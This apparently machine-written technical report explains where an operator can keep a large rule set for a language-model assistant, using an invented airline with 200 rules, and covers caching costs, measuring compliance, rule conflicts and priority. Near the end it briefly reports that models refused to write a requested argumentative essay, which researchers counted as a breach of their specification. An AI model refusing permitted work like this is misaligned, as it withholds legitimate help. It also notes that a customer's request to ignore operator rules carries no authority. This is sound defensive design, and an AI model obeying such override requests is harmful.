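# Applying large rule sets to language models without filling the context window

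## What a rule set is and where its rules can be kept

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that use these models, for instance to answer customers, usually want them to obey rules. A rule is a requirement with a condition for when it applies, and often with exceptions and a priority over other rules. A deployed model's rule set is all the rules it must obey. Some AI developers publish rule sets for their own models and call them specifications or constitutions.

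The usual way to apply a rule set is to write it out in the model's instructions. This is simple and takes few tokens when there are only a handful of rules. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early test of rule-following, put the rules at the start of each conversation and used no more than three per scenario. Commercial rule sets are far larger. According to *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy documents that companies give their models can already run to about 50,000 tokens, or some 37,000 words, and a few are longer than the model can take in. Rule sets of that size raise the question of whether the rules could be kept outside the instructions.

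### An airline with 200 rules

The rest of this report uses an invented airline as its example. The airline runs a support assistant on a language model and has written 200 rules for it, each about 45 words long. Only about 12 of the 200 apply to a typical reply. Here are three of the rules.

- Refund limit: "When a customer asks for a refund, issue at most €300 without approval and send anything larger to a human agent, unless the airline cancelled the flight, in which case refund the full fare. This rule takes precedence over every rule about tone or goodwill."
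- Tone: "When a customer writes about a delay, a cancellation or lost property, begin with one sentence that acknowledges the trouble, then give the facts. Do not joke and do not use exclamation marks. Skip the acknowledgement if an earlier reply in the conversation already contains one."
- Baggage: "For a checked bag on an economy ticket, charge €30 on a domestic flight. On an international flight the first bag is free and the second costs €60, unless the customer holds gold status: then the second is free up to 23 kg and costs €40 above that."

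The refund limit has all four parts a rule can have. Its condition is that a customer asks for a refund. Its requirement is to pay up to €300 and hand larger claims to a person. Its exception is a flight the airline cancelled, and the rule's last sentence sets its priority. Priority matters when two rules conflict. Suppose another of the 200 rules requires the assistant to settle complaints from gold members generously. When a gold member demands €500, both rules apply, and without a stated priority the text doesn't specify which one to follow.

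The baggage rule is harder for a different reason, because its conditions are nested. To reach €40, the assistant must determine the route, then whether this is the first or second bag, then the customer's status, then the weight. A mistake at any step produces a plausible but wrong price. The tone rule's exception depends on what the assistant wrote earlier. Mu and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of dependence from their test, so the right behaviour under their rules depends only on the user's latest message. Rules also differ in other ways that affect where each one should be kept ("Sorting the rules before choosing a method").

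A rule is applicable when the current request meets its condition. The airline has to prepare for all 200 rules, but only about 12 are applicable to any one request, and nobody knows which 12 until the customer writes.

### The text a model works from

Models process text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The number of tokens in a text varies with the model and the language, but OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. By that estimate, each of the airline's rules takes about 60 tokens and the whole rule set about 12,000.

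The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the rules, the conversation so far and the reply in progress. Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so the airline's rules would take up 1.2% of it. They would take up more than a third of the 32,000-token window that *Prompt Caching 201* gives for OpenAI's live-speech service.

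Rules normally go in the system prompt, the text that an operator, here the airline, places before the user's messages in every conversation. The model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, so the operator's software has to resend the system prompt and every earlier message with each request. A conversation with ten assistant replies therefore involves 120,000 tokens of rule text, nearly all of it about situations that never came up. This repetition is a more common complaint about long prompts than a full context window. The other complaint is that models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows ("Measuring how well the prompt works").

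The attention cache, also called the KV cache, removes much of the repeated computation. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the resulting scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols, with $q$ for the new token's query, $K$ and $V$ for the keys and values, and $d$ for the length of a key, the result is

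$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model can store them instead of recomputing them. The memory this requires grows in proportion to the length of the text (*More Value per Key*, 2026).

Providers also reuse these stored keys and values across requests that begin with exactly the same text. OpenAI advertises savings of up to 90% on this cached input. At that discount, the airline's 12,000 tokens would cost as much as 1,200 ordinary ones, which considerably weakens the financial case against the long prompt. But cached tokens still take up space in the context window. In OpenAI's example usage record, a request counts as 2,006 prompt tokens even though 1,920 came from the cache.

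### The numbers inside the model

A model's weights are numbers that are learned in training and then stay the same for every user and request. The models that companies now run at scale have tens to hundreds of billions of them (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*). The weights determine what a model can do without instructions.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes on the way from its input to the next token. They depend on the weights and the current text, and the model computes new ones for each new token. Tarasov and colleagues describe both weights and activations as still largely opaque. An operator therefore can't inspect a model to see whether it contains the refund limit, and can only find out by testing its behaviour.

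Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the model then begins to reproduce the patterns in those examples. The examples might be several thousand support conversations in which every refund stays within the limit.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory and leaves the operator with a second complete model to store. An adapter avoids this by adding a small set of weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. If $W$ is the original matrix, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. In an example from the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, a 4,096 by 4,096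 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width, or rank, of 32, the two thin matrices together hold 262,144, about 1.5% as many. The method assumes that two such matrices can express the change fine-tuning needs to make. Adapter files are tens of megabytes in size, and an operator can swap one for another without reloading the underlying model.

### Six places for a rule

The first place to keep the rules is the prompt, which contains the full text of every rule. A model prompted this way is called the prompted baseline. A method that keeps the rules elsewhere must perform about as well as this baseline on the same model, or save enough to justify performing worse.

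Second, the operator can keep the rules in a store outside the model. When a request comes in, a search step copies only the rules that look applicable into the prompt. Anthropic describes this general technique, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The model still works from written rules, but if the search misses one, the model writes that reply without it.

A third possibility is to replace the rule text with a shorter sequence that has the same effect. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training can find vectors, known as learned tokens, that correspond to no word in any language but influence the model much as the rule text would. A learned cache applies the same idea one step later, by putting trained keys and values directly into the attention cache. People cannot proofread either kind of replacement.

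The weights themselves are the fourth place, whether the operator changes them directly or adds an adapter. Changing a model so that it follows rules it is no longer shown is called internalisation. Liu and colleagues give it a compact definition. Write $M_\theta(q, I, P)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ that receives a user's query $q$, general instructions $I$ and the policy document $P$. Full internalisation means training the model until

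$$M_\theta(q, I, P) \sim M_\theta(q, I),$$

that is, until it gives equivalent answers without the document. In practice they leave a short identifier in the prompt, a kind of file number for the policy, because a company may have several policies and the model needs a cue for which one is in force. The definition has a gap that is easy to overlook. It asks for agreement with the prompted model, and a prompted model that gets the baggage fee wrong will pass the error on to a faithful copy.

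The fifth place to keep a rule is in the model's activations, its internal state as it runs. In activation steering, the operator's software adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in some direction, such as toward a more sober tone. This affects every reply unless another component detects when the rule's condition holds, so that the vector is added only then.

The last place is outside the model, in a guard, which is a program or second model that checks a reply or action against rules before it takes effect. The airline's payment system could refuse any transfer above €300 that lacks an approval or a cancelled flight number. The checks that Mu and colleagues wrote to detect broken rules are only a few lines of code each. A guard can stop a bad reply, but the customer gets no good one in its place unless the guard makes the model try again. If the guard is itself a language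 model, it needs the rules in its own context window, so the rule text only moves from one window to another.

The table shows how much of the main model's context each place takes up, with figures for the airline, and the minimum access an operator needs to use that place.

| Place | Rule text in the main model's context | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All of it: 12,000 tokens | Ordinary API |
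| Store consulted on demand | A little: about 720 tokens if the search finds exactly the 12 applicable rules | Ordinary API |
| Learned tokens or learned cache | A little: no readable text, but some positions in the window | The weights |
| Adapter or weights | None, or a few tokens for an identifier | Fine-tuning service, or the weights |
| Activations | None | The weights |
| Guard | None | Ordinary API |

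### Who can reach which place

An ordinary API lets a customer's software send text to a provider's model and get text back. This is enough for keeping rules in the prompt, the store or the guard, because none of these requires access to the model's internals. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them. If the weights are available, the customer can download the model, run it on machines they choose, and keep rules in any place listed in the table.

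Fine-tuning, the middle option, is becoming less available for the best-known closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs, and the models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its API, though it invites interested customers to ask. An airline starting now with either company's models should therefore plan to keep its rules in the prompt, a store and guards, and expect to negotiate for anything else.

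Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give operators more options. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that trains either a LoRA adapter or, for some models, all the weights, and lets the customer export the result. For most of its models, the service limits each training example to 8,192 tokens. The airline's 12,000-token rule set would not fit in one example, but this doesn't matter if the aim is to train the model without the rule text. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service for programmers who want to control the training themselves, offers only LoRA and also lets customers download the trained weights. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the full weights of the company's first model, Inkling, were free to download and that customers could tune it on Tinker. Learned tokens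 and activation steering require more than a service that trains on uploaded examples. The operator must control the software that runs the model, because these methods feed in vectors or alter the model's internal state during each reply.

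## Measuring how well the prompt works

Suppose the airline puts all 200 rules in the system prompt. Before it pays for anything more elaborate, it needs to know how often the assistant follows them. This is the prompted baseline for judging every other method. If the assistant follows 97% of applicable rules with an adapter, that is better than a prompted baseline of 93% but worse than one of 99%.

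### Setting up the baseline

The airline should keep the model version, prompt and settings fixed and collect several hundred customer messages, real ones where possible. For each message, someone who knows the rules marks which of the 200 apply and what a correct reply would do. The assistant then answers all the messages, and the airline counts how often it breaks a rule that applies and how often it acts on one that doesn't, such as granting gold-status baggage terms to an ordinary customer. The second kind of error has many chances to occur. If each of the 188 rules that don't apply has an independent 0.1% chance of being acted on, about 17% of replies will contain at least one such error.

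The maximum reply length is one of the settings to fix. If the baseline's limit is too low, the prompt looks worse than it is, because models that reason before answering may use up the allowance. Vasileva (2026) compared 15 models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

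A program should check replies wherever the rule allows it. The usual alternative is to have another model judge them, which can greatly overstate compliance. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used both methods to score replies to ten simultaneous rules. The program found that 21.3% of replies obeyed all ten, while GPT-4o as judge put the figure at 65.7%. If errors were independent across the ten rules, GPT-4o missed about seven in ten violations. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer judge may do better, but the airline should still have people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's.

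Five hundred test messages give a decent estimate of the overall failure rate but a poor one for any single rule. Each message involves 12 of the 200 rules, so the average rule is tested only 30 times. If a rule passes all 30 checks, that shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without a failure, so the airline will have to write extra test messages for the refund limit and other rules where mistakes are expensive.

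It helps to run the same messages again with only the applicable rules, picked by hand, in the prompt. If the model follows a rule well with the short prompt but badly with the long one, the other rules are interfering. Harada and colleagues found an extreme case in a programming test, where Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others. If the model fails to follow a rule even with the short prompt, the problem is probably the rule's wording, and moving the other rules out of the prompt won't fix it.

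### From single rules to whole replies

A customer receives a whole reply, so the share of replies with no violation matters as much as the rate for each rule. If the assistant obeys each applicable rule with probability $r$, and errors on different rules are independent, the probability that it obeys all $n$ of them is

$$P = r^{n}.$$

If 12 rules apply to each reply and the model follows each rule 99% of the time, 89% of replies comply fully. If it follows each rule 95% of the time, only 54% do. Even at 99% per rule, a system that sends 100,000 replies a day would produce about 11,400 faulty ones. For 95% of replies to comply fully, the model would have to follow each rule 99.6% of the time.

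If errors are not independent, the result can be anywhere from $1 - n(1-r)$, when no reply contains more than one error, to $r$, when all the errors occur in the same replies.

| Reliability of each rule | Lowest possible share of compliant replies | Share if errors are independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 54% | 95% |
| 99% | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

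Errors often cluster. If the assistant mistakes an international flight for a domestic one, it may break several baggage and compensation rules at once. Vasileva found that failures on rules about form were nearly independent for most pairs of rules, but a reply with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that depended on the sentence count. Clustering also appears when a test mixes easy cases with hard ones. Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, replies to eight rules obeyed each rule about 41% of the time on average. Raising that average to the eighth power predicts that 0.08% of replies would obey all eight rules, but 5.7% did, because the strong models and the easy combinations of rules produced most of the successes.

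Conflicts between rules have the opposite effect, because obeying one rule means breaking another. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested 231 pairs of rules and found 15 that no reply could satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. The remaining pairs could be satisfied, but about 12% of them still failed together more often than their separate rates would predict.

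The most common mistake with the formula is to measure each rule alone and multiply the results. Harada and colleagues tried this for ten rules, and their estimates were off by 34 percentage points on average. The estimates were within 2 points when they measured each rule with the other nine also in the prompt and then multiplied.

### How many rules a model can follow

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test that asks a model to write a business report containing every word on a list. Each word counts as one rule, the lists run from 10 words to 500, and a program checks which words appear. The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the words at 500. As the lists grew, the share of words included fell in three different patterns. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect on shorter lists, then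 dropped from 97.8% at 250 words to 62.8% at 500. GPT-4.1 declined more steadily, from 95.4% at 100 words to 48.9% at 500. Llama 4 Scout had already fallen to 54.4% at 50 words and levelled out below 10%.

Those 20 models are now old, and newer ones do far better on this test. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The 2026 models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750. GPT-5.5's score dipped once, but it still included 99% of the words at 5,000.

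This result is encouraging for keeping track of a long list, but including a word is about the easiest rule to follow. It has no conditions or exceptions and seldom interferes with other rules. The score is also an average over rules, so a report that includes 99% of 5,000 words is still missing 50 of them.

Stricter tests of 2026 models give much lower figures. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays at 10 rules, 75% at 20, 24% at 40 and 0% at 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 31% at 40 rules and 2% at 80. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt at about 40 simultaneous rules instead of polishing it further. If errors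 were independent, Sonnet 5's reliability per rule would have fallen only from 99.4% at 10 rules to 96.5% at 40.

Vasileva's limits are lower still. With rules such as avoiding a certain letter or making each sentence longer than the last, GPT-5.5 followed the whole set less than half the time once there were seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. These rules are harder than most business rules, since the models on average followed even a single one only 71% of the time. As rules were added, compliance fell twice as fast for rules about the structure of the whole reply as for rules about particular words, and it hardly fell for a ban on one word. By analogy, in a prompt with many rules, a model should follow the ban on exclamation marks in the airline's tone rule more reliably than the instruction to acknowledge the trouble only once per conversation.

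Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects that in tests like these the rules all constrain one text, so each added rule also makes the task harder. To avoid this, he has the model copy out a meaningless list of words and replace some of them according to rules of the form "for this word, write that one", so that no rule affects another. From 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, another old model, he calculates a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at the 95% level under the easiest conditions, and 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. Capacity here is the number of rules at which the estimated losses from every rule in the list together use up the model's initial margin, not the point where one replacement in 20 goes wrong. It is meant as an index for comparing models, but so far it has been calculated for only one.

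The airline also needs to measure the interference between rules that Kutomanov removes, because its rules apply to the same reply. The closest published match to its situation is *AGENTIF* (2025), which took instructions from real applications. These instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 requirements, some of them conditional. According to Kutomanov's summary, the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions, though these too were models of early 2025.

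In the other tests, nearly every rule in the prompt applies to every reply. The airline's prompt has 200 rules, but only about 12 apply to a given reply, and nobody has published a curve for that combination on current models. None of the tests includes Claude Fable 5.2. Eliav's 40 rules are therefore a reason to run the baseline, but little basis for predicting its result.

Once the airline has its own results, it can estimate how compliance changes with the number of applicable rules. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

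$$P(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bn)}},$$

where the test results determine $a$ and $b$, and found that about 500 replies were enough for a stable fit. It predicted the share of fully compliant replies for new combinations of rules to within about 10 percentage points. The curve is less reliable beyond the range of the data. When they fitted it to replies with at most five rules, its predictions for ten were off by 15 points on average, and with data for up to nine rules by 3. A trial with 20 rules therefore won't tell the airline what happens with 200.

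### Repairs to try first

The easiest fix is to remove conflicts, because a model can't follow two rules that contradict each other, however they are stored. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies conflict as an important reason models follow instructions less well as rules are added, and offers a tool that scores how much the rules conflict.

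The next thing to test is the order of the rules. In IFScale, models were more likely to miss words late in the list than early ones, and the difference peaked at 150 to 200 rules, which is the airline's range. In Kutomanov's test, success barely fell over the first eight rules, but the odds of success for rules 65 to 128 were only about a third of those for the first. A rule that works 99% of the time at the top of the list would work about 97% of the time in those later positions. Vasileva found practically no effect of order with 12 or fewer rules. Some models in earlier work that Kutomanov reviews favoured later items, so the airline should try its most important rules both early and late in the list.

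In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 points and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's. No format was consistently best, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse when the rules were written as prose or a table.

Repeating the rules at the end of the input has better support. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test by Epstein and colleagues in which requirements accumulate over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Restating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models were from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, and they struggled partly because they had to find requirements scattered through the conversation. The airline's rules are already in one place, so the gain should be smaller and come mostly in long conversations.

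A model can also rewrite the list once, merging overlapping rules and noting which rule takes priority when two conflict. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this for lists of 8 to 20 rules. Compliance rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change reliably for Sonnet 4.6. Operators using small, cheap models have the most to gain. Asking the model to plan before writing had no effect in Vasileva's test, and asking it to correct its own draft helped the two strongest models she tried follow at most about one more rule. Elder and colleagues gained up to 4 points by correcting replies written under ten rules.

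### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot examples are sample requests with correct replies, placed in the prompt beside the rules or instead of them. They are good for showing when a condition applies. The refund limit has an exception for when "the airline cancelled the flight", but it is unclear whether this covers a flight moved to the next day. The operator can settle this with two examples, one in which a customer whose flight moved by a day receives the full fare, and one in which a customer whose flight moved by an hour is subject to the €300 limit. The operator could write the same distinction as a sentence, but only after noticing that it was missing, and collecting examples is a good way to notice.

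Examples are weaker at conveying a precise number or an order of priority. Two refunds of €180 and €250 fit a limit of €260 as well as one of €300. A model may also pick up an accidental pattern in the examples, such as every customer who got a full refund being polite. The examples should therefore accompany the rule text, and each pair should differ only in the fact that decides the case.

The length of examples limits how many conditions they can cover. If an example takes 150 words, or about 200 tokens, two for each of the airline's 200 rules would add 80,000 tokens, nearly seven times the length of the rules themselves. A rule with nested conditions needs more than two ("Sorting the rules before choosing a method"). Two examples for each of the ten rules with the worst baseline results would add only 4,000 tokens. Harada and colleagues gave their models no examples, so their results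 don't show how much of the decline examples could prevent. The airline can find out by running its test messages with and without examples, using none of the test messages as examples.

### What caching saves

At 100,000 requests a day, the airline sends 1.2 billion tokens of rule text daily. Prices vary by model, but at an illustrative $1 per million input tokens, the rules would cost $1,200 a day without caching. The full 90% discount for cached input would reduce that to $120 a day, or about $44,000 a year. If one request in 20 missed the cache and were billed at the full price, the daily cost would be $174.

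Caching also shortens the wait before a reply begins. It doesn't improve compliance or free up space in the context window, because the model still works from the full set of rules.

The discount depends on requests beginning with identical text, so the rules and examples should come first, followed by the date, the customer's name and the booking. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input would cost the full $1,200 a day, because the second copy would follow text that differs in every conversation. Repeating only the 60-token refund limit would cost $6 a day.

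Moving the rules out of the prompt may save little money. Sending only the 12 applicable rules, uncached, would cost $72 a day, which is $48 less than sending the full set cached, before counting the cost of finding those rules ("Loading only the rules that apply"). At a tenth of the traffic, the difference is under $5 a day. Unless the model is expensive, the traffic is very heavy or the window is small, the airline's reason for moving the rules will have to be compliance.

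### Deciding whether to keep it

A single pass mark for all 200 rules would hide the most serious failures. If 5,000 customers a day ask for refunds and the assistant applies the refund limit correctly 99% of the time, it makes 50 wrong refund decisions a day. The same success rate would probably be acceptable for the tone rule. The airline should set a tolerable failure rate for each rule, or at least for each group of similar rules, before it sees the results.

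If every group passes, the airline can keep the prompt and focus on updating the rules. If the only failures are in a few rules that are costly to break, it can add a guard for those ("Checking rules in code or with a second model") and leave the others where they are. The case for moving many rules out of the prompt is strongest when failures are widespread, the repairs have not fixed them, and the same rules work well in the short prompt with only the applicable rules.

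## Sorting the rules before choosing a method

The airline needs to know what kinds of rules it has before it decides where to keep them, because a method that fixes one kind of error may do nothing for another. Using an exclamation mark in a reply about a lost suitcase is an error of habit, while charging €60 for a free bag results from a mistake somewhere in a chain of decisions.

### From policy document to rule list

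Companies usually write policy documents for employees, who tolerate repetition and fill in what is missing. Turning such a document into a list of separate rules takes five steps.

1. Split the text wherever the assistant could break one part while obeying the rest. The tone rule becomes four entries: acknowledge the trouble first, then give the facts, don't joke, don't use exclamation marks. An exception stays with the requirement it limits, so the refund limit remains one entry.
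2. Merge duplicates, and note where each copy stood in the document, because someone will eventually edit one copy and forget the other.
3. Write out the condition and the exceptions so that two people would agree on whether they hold. "When a customer writes about a delay" leaves it unclear whether someone who only asks if a flight is on time should get the acknowledgement.
4. Record which rules this one overrides and which override it.
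5. Record what evidence would show a violation. For the refund limit, that is the payment record, any approval and the flight's status in the booking system. The customer's own account of a cancellation is not enough.

The last step exposes vague rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes how the company writes the rule set for its own models, sets a useful standard. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic request that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule.

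Splitting raises the count above 200. The airline can still compare later results with its baseline if the four tone entries keep the original rule's number with a letter added. The list can also give each rule's purpose, which helps staff settle unclear cases. Whether the model should see the purpose is a separate question ("Training on documents that explain the rules").

### Four kinds of rule

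Liu and colleagues sort policy statements by what the model must do with them. A factual statement, such as how many business days a refund takes (five to seven), must be recalled accurately. A behavioural rule requires or forbids a general way of acting without altering the steps of the task. Their example is an instruction to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. A simple conditional rule makes the next step depend on one easy check, such as letting the assistant cancel a trip only if the customer hasn't flown any of it. A complex conditional rule has several branches or nested conditions, like a baggage allowance that varies with membership tier and cabin.

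A rule's wording can suggest the wrong type. The airline's tone rule begins with "when", but it is behavioural because the customer gets the same refund or rebooking whether or not the assistant follows it.

For complex rules, the list should also give the depth, which is the largest number of decisions the assistant must make one after another. The airline's baggage rule has a depth of four (route, bag number, status and weight). Counting the depth by hand is safer. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use for automatic sorting includes a sample rule about in-flight meals that is labeled with a complexity of five, although no path through it involves more than three decisions.

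That prompt is still a good way to get a first draft of the list. It instructs a model to name the tasks customers can request, divide the policy into separate statements, and label each one with its kind and the tasks it affects. Liu and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on policies from τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. Judged against their own labels, the model found every complex conditional rule but only 60% of the factual statements and 55% of the behavioural rules. A newer model may miss fewer, but someone should still check that every sentence in the original document either has an entry in the list or is only background.

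### What nesting does to a prompted model

The distinction between the four kinds matters more if models handle some better than others from a prompt. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen, a program that generates artificial policy documents of controlled difficulty, along with databases, tools and customer requests. The documents describe numbered tasks and attributes with meaningless names, so models can't rely on knowledge of real airlines.

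CC-Gen has two main settings, task count and depth. At a task count of $N$, the policy defines $N$ tasks, each requiring $N$ values that the model must work out from the rules and the database. At a depth of $K$, working out a value involves if-else conditions nested $K$ deep. A request counts as a success only if the model performs the whole sequence of actions correctly. The table gives success rates for two models with the full policy in the prompt.

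| Model | Depth | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 83% | 82% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 79% | 62% | 47% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 68% | 53% | 42% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 84% | 75% | 71% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 58% | 35% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 64% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

With five tasks, Qwen3-32B falls from 82% to 53% as the depth rises from one to three. With twelve tasks, it falls from 71% to 11%. More tasks inevitably lower the score somewhat when every value must be right, but in a separate trial, the smaller Qwen3-8B also got a smaller share of the individual values right. When it called the right tool, that share fell from 96% with three tasks to 77% with twelve at a depth of one, and from 88% to 30% at a depth of two. Increasing the number of databases from three to ten only lowered its success rate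 from 91% to 88%.

These are old models, and each result comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's higher score at depth three than at depth two, with three tasks, is probably noise. Current models should do much better, but I expect nested rules to remain harder than flat ones. The airline's baggage rule is deeper than anything in the table. The airline should therefore break down its baseline results by kind and depth. It can also try rewriting each nested rule as a flat list of cases, which takes five lines for baggage.

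### Finding conflicts and gaps

Two rules conflict if some request triggers both and no reply can satisfy both. Write $c_i(x)$ for "situation $x$ meets the condition of rule $i$" and $A_i(x)$ for the set of replies that would satisfy the rule. Rules $i$ and $j$ conflict if there is an $x$ for which

$$c_i(x) \wedge c_j(x) \quad\text{and}\quad A_i(x) \cap A_j(x) = \varnothing .$$

The τ-bench airline policy, which Liu and colleagues reprint, contains two rules that can conflict. One allows the assistant to cancel any business-class booking, and the other prohibits it from cancelling a trip once the customer has used any part of it. Both apply when a business-class passenger has flown out and wants to cancel the return flight. An employee would probably guess that the second rule takes precedence, but the policy doesn't specify which one does.

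Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to read. Most pairs can't conflict because they concern different tasks, so the airline can compare rules within each task. If 30 rules concern refunds, that task has 435 pairs. For each pair, a model can try to write a request that triggers both rules and a reply that obeys both. Staff then need to review only the pairs where it fails. Comparing pairs misses the rarer conflicts that involve three rules.

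Writing out all the cases of a rule reveals its gaps. The airline's baggage rule has no price for a third bag on an international flight, and it doesn't cover a trip that combines a domestic and an international leg. The refund limit doesn't specify whether €300 is the maximum per request, per booking or per customer, which matters when a customer asks for €250 twice.

Disagreement between models can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Twelve models answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer on each value, from 0 (most opposed) to 6 (most in favour), and measured disagreement as the standard deviation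 of these scores. Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. By majority vote, the judges found all five answers non-compliant in 9.7% of high-disagreement cases and 0.7% of low-disagreement cases.

When five different answers all fail, the rules themselves are a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found rules that contradict each other, such as assuming good intentions and refusing risky information, and rules with too little detail. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence, and the judges rated every answer as compliant even though only some suggested safer alternatives.

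Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the specification's commitment to present any point of view. A smaller version of the test would be enough for the airline. Three or four models would answer a few dozen awkward requests per task, with the relevant rules in the prompt. Staff would examine the cases where the answers differ and a sample of those where they agree.

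Conflicts between rules are best settled before anyone writes training examples. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are not specific enough, annotators and training algorithms have to determine how to apply them. Whoever labeled the examples would then be choosing the airline's refund policy.

### Deciding which rule wins

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a real example of a ranked rule set. It assigns each instruction one of these levels, from highest to lowest:

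- Root: fixed rules in the document itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: OpenAI's other rules, which it can vary between products or groups of users.
- Developer: instructions from companies that build on the model, such as the airline.
- User: requests from the person in the conversation, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.
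- No authority: quoted text, web pages and the output of tools.

Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower level, and within the same level, a later message overrides an earlier one. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

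Under this ordering, a customer can't cancel the refund limit by asking the assistant to ignore it. But the ordering doesn't resolve conflicts among the airline's own rules. All 200 arrive in one developer message, so they have the same authority, and the preference for later instructions applies to separate messages. The airline has to rank its rules itself, perhaps with legal duties first, then payment limits, procedures, and finally tone and goodwill.

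Assigning levels takes less work than ranking pairs of rules, since each rule needs only one label. It also prevents cycles, where rule A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Two rules at the same level still need a tie-breaker. Doing nothing works as a tie-breaker for OpenAI's root rules, most of which are prohibitions, but it could deny the airline's customers money they are owed. For the airline, passing the case to a human agent would be safer.

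If the airline expects a conflict to come up often, the rule should include how to resolve it. OpenAI does this in its rule against lying, where it mentions the competing rule about warmth and explains that the assistant should be polite without telling white lies. The last sentence of the airline's refund limit does the same for conflicts with tone and goodwill.

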